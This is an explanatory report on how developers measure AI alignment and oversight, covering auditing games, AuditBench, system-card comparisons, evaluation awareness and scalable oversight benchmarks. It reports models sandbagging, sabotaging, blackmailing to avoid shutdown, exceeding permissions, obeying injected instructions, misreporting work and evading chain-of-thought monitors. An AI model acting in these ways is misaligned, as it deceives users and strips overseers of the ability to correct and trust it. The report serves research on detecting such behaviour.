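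Anthropic did much better in a game with cruder faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of these models and for each of two models without planted faults. A researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits then examined the results and classified all five models correctly.

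| Game | Faulty models caught | Sound models flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 160 person-hours |
| Sandbagging, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 80 more person-hours |
| Overt sabotage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Under 2 hours |

The numbers are small, and the games differ in too many ways to credit the better result to the auditing method. The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost these findings when it summarized thousands of transcripts, and the researcher recovered them by reading the highest-scoring ones. The sound models were also more erratic than Anthropic's released models. If they had behaved as well as the released models, the average scores alone would have exposed every saboteur.

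### Automated auditors and AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start each attempt without that knowledge. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that repeatedly played the game designed by Marks and colleagues. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and 42% when the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were essential to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may not apply to other models.

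A second agent built tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent looked for worrying behaviour of any kind and found seven of the ten planted behaviours, but people had to review many transcripts to pick them out.

AuditBench allows comparisons across many more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, training two on example conversations and two on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all four to imitate answers that kept the behaviour secret, and also penalised one model in each pair for confessing.

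An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This scoring ignores false alarms, so an agent with a 5% chance of being right on each of ten independent guesses would succeed 40% of the time.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
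|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model prompts the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor released by Anthropic | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

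The first three techniques brought no improvement when the agent had to use them without a helper model. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these faults.

The averages also hide large differences between faults. When the fault was withholding information that might harm animals, agents found it in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 when they also had Petri's summaries. For deference to mistaken users, the summaries raised the count from 17 to 41. In one set of models, agents found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 using text completion with a helper. A developer who chose tools by average success could therefore miss some faults.

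The method of planting the faults mattered about as much. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and only imitated secretive answers, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and received penalties for confessing. On this hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

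Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of the model's internal activity. A fault that developed over the whole course of training may leave more scattered traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, and some of their results suggest that planting the faults made the tools more effective. Text completion, in which a model continues a document, worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Another model praised everything Anthropic researchers did but treated other people normally. When the agent made it write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, apparently repeating its training conversations. A tool that finds such remnants may find much less in a model whose fault arose in another way.

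Planting can also make faults harder to find. The bugs McAleese and colleagues inserted were more severe on average than the natural ones, and harder for people to spot. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag doesn't need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might read its plan. But their method may have made the hidden ability easier to restore than it would be in a model with its own reasons for hiding it. A detection rate for planted faults therefore can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum for natural ones.

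An attempt to plant a fault can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an ordinary Qwen model. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model. Only seven passed. An auditor who misses a behaviour that the model barely has would be unfairly marked wrong. The screening doesn't undermine the main AuditBench results, which come from Llama models that the benchmark's creators had checked separately.

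Some detection rates may depend mostly on how openly a model reveals its fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical tasks and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentioned its bias and how often an auditor without access to the model's internals identified the bias. Tools that examined or altered internal activity helped with racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to identify. A high detection rate on models that often mention their faults is weak evidence that the same auditor would detect a fault that a model rarely mentions.

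Auditors in these tests also know they are looking for something. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the researcher in the sabotage game knew what kind of fault to look for. In an ordinary audit, there may be no fault, and nobody can say when the search is complete. Flattery was easy to detect when someone looked for it, and AuditBench agents reliably found it through ordinary chat. But OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update without running any test that measured sycophancy.

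### Checking against faults found later

Researchers can answer some of these objections by checking whether methods that work on planted faults also find natural ones. The code experiments provide the best evidence. McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people made this comparison. CriticGPT also caught more natural bugs, with fewer false claims, than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. Training on planted bugs therefore seems to have helped the critic find natural ones.

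The same researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because reviewers with critiques saw only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and a convincing but wrong critique could have influenced them. Still, directing people to answers that are more likely to have problems is useful.

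For whole models, the evidence is mostly individual discoveries. Anthropic reports that the agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also found natural ones in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that some conversations drifted into. This confirms that the agent can find unplanted behaviour, but it doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many behaviours it missed. If developers recorded which faults found after release had been missed by their auditors, they could better estimate that number, though it would still exclude faults that nobody ever notices.

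In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce proposes running code to obtain known answers about natural behaviour, without planting faults. To test for sandbagging, for example, a program would have a model do 20 tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. Another model would grade the work from 0 to 10, and the program would report sandbagging if the average was more than 1.5 points lower with the label. Transluce plans to train an oversight model to predict the results of many such programs. Each result would be correct for the question as the program defines it, but people would still have to decide whether a drop of 1.5 points amounts to sandbagging, and a weak grader's scores might not show the drop.

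## What developers measure during training and deployment

To learn whether a new model behaves better than the one it will replace, a developer has to take the same measurements of both. Companies publish many of these comparisons in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Most of the figures measure the model's behaviour. They don't show whether the people and programs monitoring the model have become better at noticing bad behaviour, an ability that can decline even while the model's behaviour improves.

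### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI's late 2026 post *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed evaluations, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

When OpenAI finds a way that a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to test later models for that failure. Some of these tasks check whether an agent (a model that carries out work with software tools) bypasses an explicit refusal or hides an obstacle that stopped it from finishing. Fixed tasks are easy to repeat, but they cover only failures that someone has already thought of, and a model may detect that the situation is artificial.

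Observation can reveal failures that nobody predicted. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often automated monitors flag a model, and may change or pause the training as a result. But users and tasks change over time, so if employees give a new model harder jobs, its failures may increase even though its behaviour on any given job hasn't got worse. Monitors also miss some failures, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next.

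OpenAI holds the tasks constant by replaying past conversations, with identifying details removed, and having different models continue from the same point. When the model being tested is an agent, another language model simulates the tools' responses, using a saved copy of the files. Mistakes in the simulation can reveal to the agent that it isn't doing real work.

The auditor agents use a large amount of computing power to search for failures. They change a task, watch the model's response and adjust their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. This kind of search can find failures too rare to appear in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how common they are. OpenAI turns some of the findings into fixed evaluations to compare models.

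### Two models on the same tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. All the tests in this table are OpenAI's own except the one on data labels. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran that test in a simulated research task.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
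| Trying to get round a refusal by a second model that reviews commands | 5% | 0% |
| Working around an access error or similar warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing harm such as an unauthorized purchase in office tasks | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
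| Severe misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so the model can't have trained on them. The results are therefore better evidence of a general change than a good score on a test that developers had trained against. The third test followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on similar hacking problems broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. In this test, the agent faces a problem it may not be able to solve, while an easier target with the same prize is on equipment it has no permission to attack. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to imitate this test, although its training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in general.

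The table's figures for the office tasks are for agents given a written policy on when they must ask the user for approval. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. The policy prevented more than half of the older model's failures without any retraining, which left less for better training to improve.

The replay covered 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. It flagged 73 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, the true fall could be anywhere from about 30% to 70% because of random variation alone. Flags for milder actions also became less common, though Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than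 its predecessor.

OpenAI warns that results of zero failures need careful interpretation. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI reports no failures in 151 tasks in which it gave misleading hints to "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%, about thirty times the rate of severe flags in the replayed coding tasks.

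Astra did less well in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave it simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing identities to get harmful code accepted into someone else's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

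### Separating behaviour from ability

General ability can also make a model look safer. Ren and colleagues proposed a way to check for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of many models, they combined scores on ordinary capability benchmarks into one number using the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated how strongly this number correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

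If a safety benchmark's scores have a correlation near 1 with general ability, the benchmark ranks models almost exactly as a general ability test would. Its scores will probably rise with each new generation of models, whether or not anyone works on safety. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many popular safety benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthfulness. Such a benchmark may still measure something people want, but a rising score on it is poor evidence that safety research has achieved anything.

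The method needs scores from many models, so it can't be used to compare just two. But OpenAI's later results include a useful third model, GPT-6 Sol, a smaller relative of Astra. It did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tests overall and slightly worse at debugging research code, but it never attacked the off-limits server, which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in most runs. It also misrepresented its coding work about one eighth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol and received 36% fewer severe flags in replayed tasks. Greater ability can't easily explain these improvements. However, GPT-6 Sol was only modestly better at respecting warnings, and it obeyed the message board's improper instructions in 11% of the cases where it found the board.

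### When a test changes

OpenAI revised five of its alignment tests less than three weeks after publishing the system card. On the new versions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the command reviewer in 7.3% of runs, up from 5%, and attacked the off-limits server in 59.6%, up from 55.4%. If a new model scored 6% on the revised reviewer test, it would look worse than GPT-5.6 Sol when compared with the old 5%, but it would be slightly better when compared with the revised 7.3%. OpenAI avoided this problem by running the older models on the revised tests too.

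Ratios can change even more. One test gives a model a task that requires a web search when the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if it doesn't mention this. In the original card, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. After the revision, OpenAI added figures of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly fifty. OpenAI also notes that its comparisons may use a later version of an older model than the one it originally tested, so results under the same model name may come from different versions.

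Developers also have good reason to replace a test that every model passes, because it can't show further improvement. OpenAI says it keeps making its safety tests harder for this reason, and that their results don't directly represent misbehaviour in the real world. The way it finds harder cases can favour newer models. Its jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, came from attacker programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that those models were bound to score badly, so part of Astra's advantage comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Testing old and new models on cases that neither had influenced would be fairer.

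### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI also studies metagaming, a broader term for a model's reasoning about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI found that metagaming in o3 and later models increased during training aimed at improving capabilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

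If models behave better when they suspect a test, measured failure rates can fall without any improvement in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real cases but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of all tests, its measured failure rate is 5%. A successor that behaves identically in real use but suspects 90% of tests would have a measured rate of 1%, a drop of four fifths.

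Expressed awareness of being tested has been rising. Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort, and in 50.6% when Astra reasoned longest. Given these rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra showed signs of awareness 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. A model judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

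OpenAI then looked only at the replayed tasks in which neither model had expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags, so expressed suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. Suspicion that the models didn't express might still explain it. OpenAI identified suspicion from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

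Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, which surprised OpenAI's researchers. The test therefore overstated how often these models ignore warnings. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that thinks an access error is a puzzle set by an examiner might assume it should find a way round it. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing models, even though it gave the wrong rate for each.

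The UK institute had the same difficulty. Astra often considered that its hacking challenge might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are fake, the attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But this is reassuring only if the model's conclusions are reliable, and in earlier real incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

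### The case that models are becoming more aligned

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He was worried in early 2025, when the first models with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and deceived users. Many of these models also resorted to blackmail in test scenarios where people planned to shut them down.

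Leike's main evidence is automated auditing, which he calls the best alignment measure available, though very imperfect. Researchers give an auditor agent a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on an illegal market. The agent tries to make the model misbehave, and a separate model judges the conversation. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Leike reports that OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over roughly the same period, and that GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

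He also reports that simple measures worked. Anthropic added training examples and rewards aimed at the behaviour in the blackmail scenarios, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards that behaviour almost disappeared from the tests. Anthropic also removed a training dataset that had caused much of the evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5, and the final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. If awareness had only been masking misalignment, we would expect more misalignment to show up in tests once awareness fell.

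This is reasonable evidence that the Claude models of late 2025 behaved better than those of the spring, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour that the auditors don't provoke. After training aimed at one kind of scenario, a low failure rate in that scenario is a poor guide to behaviour in others. A falling audit score could also mean that the remaining faults have become harder to find. Agents investigating models with planted faults often failed to identify the faults, especially when training had also penalised the models for confessing.

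Leike cautions that the present problem is the easy version, because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he says, improving a model would be more like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. For much of 2025, Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard tasks without clear answers and, by his account, made little progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but he too thinks many things will break down once models far exceed human ability. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the researcher Seth Herd says good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence about a more capable system that works independently.

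Leike answers that people don't have to align a superhuman system themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could read its work because they are experts in the field. A reader commented on his post that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Research also involves many small judgements, such as which results to plot, and nobody could check them all. The finding that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes gives the comment some support. Leike suggests having models repeat their most interesting results many times, which would catch accidental errors but not ones that every copy makes.

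### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Measurements of behaviour can change a company's release plans. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, though the Wall Street Journal's original report didn't identify the evaluations. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it described its work to users.

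The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the job is complete. Jain said it was hard to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but also respects limits. A company that measured only completed tasks would have counted GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause and keep using the same base model.

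The decision shows that alignment tests can outweigh commercial reasons to release a model, whereas OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. It doesn't show how bad the results must be to stop a release. OpenAI later announced two more models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to their system card, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work. That sounds similar to one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much less serious the fault was in the new models.

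Mowshowitz also objects to treating equal scores as a sign of stability. He expects tests to become more misleading and the demands on alignment to rise as models improve, so he considers a model that only matches its predecessor to be falling behind. This is more a judgement about risk than a measurement, but progress since GPT-5.5 hasn't been steady either. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that those models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted. GPT-6 Astra reversed that, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse again, and GPT-6.2 stayed at about the same level except in its reporting.

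### Whether the monitors kept up

OpenAI also measures how well its oversight works. A monitoring model reads the work of agents that use GPT-6 Astra, both inside and outside the company, and serious alerts within the company can bring in people able to stop the work. To test such monitors, OpenAI gives them tasks in which a model misbehaves and records how much of the misbehavior they catch. One version of the monitor receives only the chain of thought, another receives only the actions and final output, and a third receives everything.

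Astra's chain of thought contained incriminating information less often than its predecessor's. Astra could also do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which leaves the monitor less to read. And it was far better at controlling what it wrote. OpenAI tested this by giving models a question together with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something unrelated. These are the success rates for chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

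| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one case, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then correctly answered a question about an American official. A monitor that read only this reasoning would have had no information about how the model reached its answer.

Most evasion tests instructed the model to hide its behaviour, so they measure ability rather than inclination. Even when instructed, Astra almost never got sabotage past a monitor that was configured for that environment and had access to everything. It had some success in keeping the production monitor from assigning the top priority, which alerts the security team. It could also deliberately underperform on tests without detection. A record of its actions is less useful for catching this, because a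 deliberate mistake can look like an accidental one. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, but described the loss of monitorability as substantial. According to the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

This decline could account for part of the improvement in behaviour. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a monitor judge the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less about its intentions could have received fewer flags for the same conduct. This would explain the whole fall from 73 severe flags to 34 only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than half its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, which are visible in the record of actions. The off-limits server test doesn't have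 this weakness, because an attack is visible without the chain of thought, though a model may guess that the server is a trap.

OpenAI directly tested a model that oversees an agent by reviewing its commands. Researchers took records of employees' agents at work and made small edits so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had permitted it. They made 30 such cases in each of six categories and measured how many the reviewer rejected. To check for false alarms, they also measured how many of 5,000 unedited requests it rejected. The reviewer did slightly less well when it was unclear what the user had authorized. Unlike counting the agent's own failures, repeating this test with each new agent and reviewer would show whether oversight was improving.

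### Oversight protocols in production

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* says that no frontier AI company is documented as using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a protocol. OpenAI uses AI monitors and an AI command reviewer in production to supervise a very capable model on more work than people could read. A person who examines an agent's work because of a monitor's alert is using AI help to reach a judgement, which is a simple oversight protocol in the broad sense.

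The claim is better supported for procedures such as debate. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-6 Astra don't describe any such procedure. OpenAI's monitors mostly look for forbidden actions and false reports, not for errors in work that is too difficult for the reviewer. Its 2024 trial of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data came closer, but it was an experiment. Companies may also use methods they haven't published, so the lack of documented cases is only moderate evidence that there are none.

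The same paper treats the volume of AI work as a greater concern than its difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Leading open-source AI projects are producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. Fewer human comments don't prove that more errors get through, since automated reviewers may catch them. To find out, companies could trace defects back to see how much human and automated review the faulty work had received, as Chan and colleagues suggest in a proposal the paper discusses.

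## Measurement on tasks that humans cannot judge

A company can trace a defect to the review that missed it only if somebody eventually notices the defect. Nobody may notice the defects in some future work, such as a model's proof that no mathematician can follow, or its safety argument about its successor with an error too subtle for any reviewer to find. Researchers want scalable oversight for this kind of work, but nearly all their measurements come from tasks whose answers somebody already knew.

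### From an answer key to an extrapolation

The argument behind this worry has five steps:

1. To score an overseer, researchers compare its verdicts with an answer key.
2. To make a key, someone has to be able to settle the answers.
3. Every measured success therefore comes from a task that someone could judge.
4. People need scalable oversight most on tasks that nobody can judge.
5. The claim that a protocol will work on those tasks is therefore an extrapolation.

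Step 2 has exceptions. Experimenters know about a fault they planted even if no expert could find it, a computer can check some proofs, and the answers to some questions become known later. But each exception covers only certain tasks. For a research plan or a judgement about whether a new model is safe, there is usually no score, and people have to infer how good the oversight was.

Extrapolation can be sound. Engineers test small models of ships in tanks and trust the results because they know which forces change with size. Oversight researchers would need similar knowledge of why a protocol works. Debate, for example, relies on a judge being able to check one disputed step of an argument that is too long to check as a whole. Results from today's debates may well carry over if a superhuman argument is only a longer chain of steps that people can follow, but they probably won't if single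 steps use concepts that the judge doesn't have. It would also be encouraging if scores held steady as tasks approached the limit of what experts can judge.

Extrapolating from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't would fail if the model behaved differently when nobody could check its work. Evaluation awareness could cause this, but the model would only need to estimate whether anyone could catch a false answer. Suppose that people can check 80% of a model's tasks, and that the model is honest on all of these but deceives its users on 30% of the rest. Its measured rate of deception would be zero, but its real rate across all tasks would be 6%. More experiments on checkable tasks would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

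Errors that experts share are a separate problem, because they end up in the answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. Most 19th-century physicists accepted it without supporting evidence, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to abandon it. If leading physicists had written an answer key in 1880, a model that denied the aether's existence would have been marked wrong.

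### GPQA and the shrinking range of usable tasks

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of several hundred multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They intended it partly as a testbed for scalable oversight, so they wanted questions that specialists could answer but other clever people could not. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. So did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average.

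| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access, 2023 | Full set | 34% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Full set | 39% |
| Experts in the field, 2023 | Full set | 65% |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI, 2024 | Diamond subset | 69.7% |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Diamond subset | 77.3% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Diamond subset | 91.9% |

Guessing would score 25%. The experts' 2023 score rises to 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The Diamond subset contains 198 questions that experts had mostly answered correctly and non-experts had mostly got wrong, so the two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable. Still, the order has clearly changed. In 2023, the best model was only slightly ahead of the non-experts, and within about a year a model had passed the experts.

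Sandwiching requires a model that performs between the non-experts and the experts, and on these questions models stayed in that range only briefly. The answer key is still usable because the question writers worked out the answers in advance. An experiment could still test whether non-experts can catch the model's mistakes, but a model that scores 91.9% on 198 questions makes only 16. If overseers caught half of these, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Some of the 16 may also be mistakes in the key.

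Usable tasks must meet two conditions that increasingly conflict. The overseer must be unable to do the task alone, and the model must still fail often enough for its failures to be measured. Researchers can write harder questions, but then fewer people can check the answers.

### Faulty keys at the frontier

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that even a benchmark written and reviewed by experts can have errors in a large share of its problems. Mathematicians wrote the problems to be difficult even for specialists, gave each one a definite answer that a program could check, and reviewed one another's work. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, though an error in a problem doesn't always make its answer wrong.

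A faulty answer key does more damage as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions, the model is right on 98% of all questions, and the model never gives the key's wrong answer. The model then appears to fail on about 7% of questions, but in about 70% of these apparent failures the model is right and the key is wrong. In an oversight experiment, people would lose points for correctly siding with the model on those questions and gain points for wrongly objecting.

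Stronger models can help people find errors in an answer key, since a capable model's disagreement with the key is a good reason to recheck the answer. But if reviewers recheck only the answers where models differ from the key, they will miss every error that the models share with it. After enough rounds of correction, the key will match the models more closely, whether or not the remaining answers are right.

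### What an artificial gap leaves out

When models become more capable than the available experts, researchers can restore a capability gap by making the overseer weaker. In experiments with QuALITY, for instance, they limited participants' reading time or hid the story from the judge. The answer key remains reliable because people with enough time and the full text can still answer the questions correctly.

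However, an overseer weakened in this way may only need to see the right passage, as in the debates about a hidden story. A protocol could therefore score very well by supplying missing information, yet not help someone who has all the evidence and still can't tell whether the conclusion follows.

Models that compete with a hurried human reader mostly make mistakes that an unhurried reader would recognise, but Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable research agents to make some mistakes that don't resemble human ones. One of their examples is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the tested model what the test is for. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

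Using a small model as the overseer avoids part of the problem, because its reasoning really is weaker. But people might not fail in the same places. Researchers who limit human overseers can at least vary the limit. If a protocol helps participants equally whether they have one minute, five minutes or an hour, its benefit probably doesn't depend on saving them time.

### Training on easy tasks and scoring on hard ones

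People can't supervise the hardest tasks, so another approach is to measure how much a model learns from reliable supervision of easier ones. To simulate this limit, researchers hide the answers to hard problems during training and use them only for the final test.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. It treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and provided their solutions, but provided only the questions for levels 4 and 5. A 34-billion-parameter mathematics model trained to imitate worked solutions from every level solved 35.4% of the test problems at the first attempt, and one trained to imitate only the easy solutions solved 32.2%. With a different set of worked solutions, the scores were 25.6% and 24.8%.

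They then tested whether the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder problems better than the ability to write them. They trained reward models on easy problems to recognise correct steps and final answers, and used these models to choose among many attempts at each problem. One method was a weighted vote, in which each attempt counts in proportion to its reward score. If seven attempts reach the answer 12 with an average score of 0.3, that answer totals 2.1. If five attempts reach 15 with an average score of 0.6, that answer totals 3.0, so the method selects 15 even though fewer attempts reached it.

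With 1,024 attempts per problem, the larger model reached 52.5% in this way. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% after reinforcement learning guided by a reward model trained on easy problems, while models of that size that imitated solutions from all five levels scored at most 31.4%. A good evaluator trained on easy problems can therefore help a model more than example solutions to hard problems.

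These percentages cover test problems from all five levels, roughly half of them easy, although Sun and colleagues report that the reward models helped especially on the hard ones. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote the training solutions, so the "human" supervision was partly simulated. A more basic limit is that a hard competition problem may consist largely of the same steps as an easy one, combined in a longer or less obvious way. A reward model that recognises a valid algebra step can use that skill at any level, but an unsolved scientific problem may require kinds of steps that no easy problem contains.

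Peter Hase and colleagues got an encouraging result on other subjects in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They measured the supervision gap recovered, which compares a model's scores on hard questions after different kinds of training:

supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

If a model scores 50% on hard questions without any examples, 68% after easy examples and 70% after hard ones, the easy examples recover 18 of the 20 points gained from hard ones, or 90%. Hase and colleagues usually found between 70% and 100%, using several definitions of difficulty. They concluded that developers may do better to collect easy examples, since hard ones cost more and their labels contain more mistakes.

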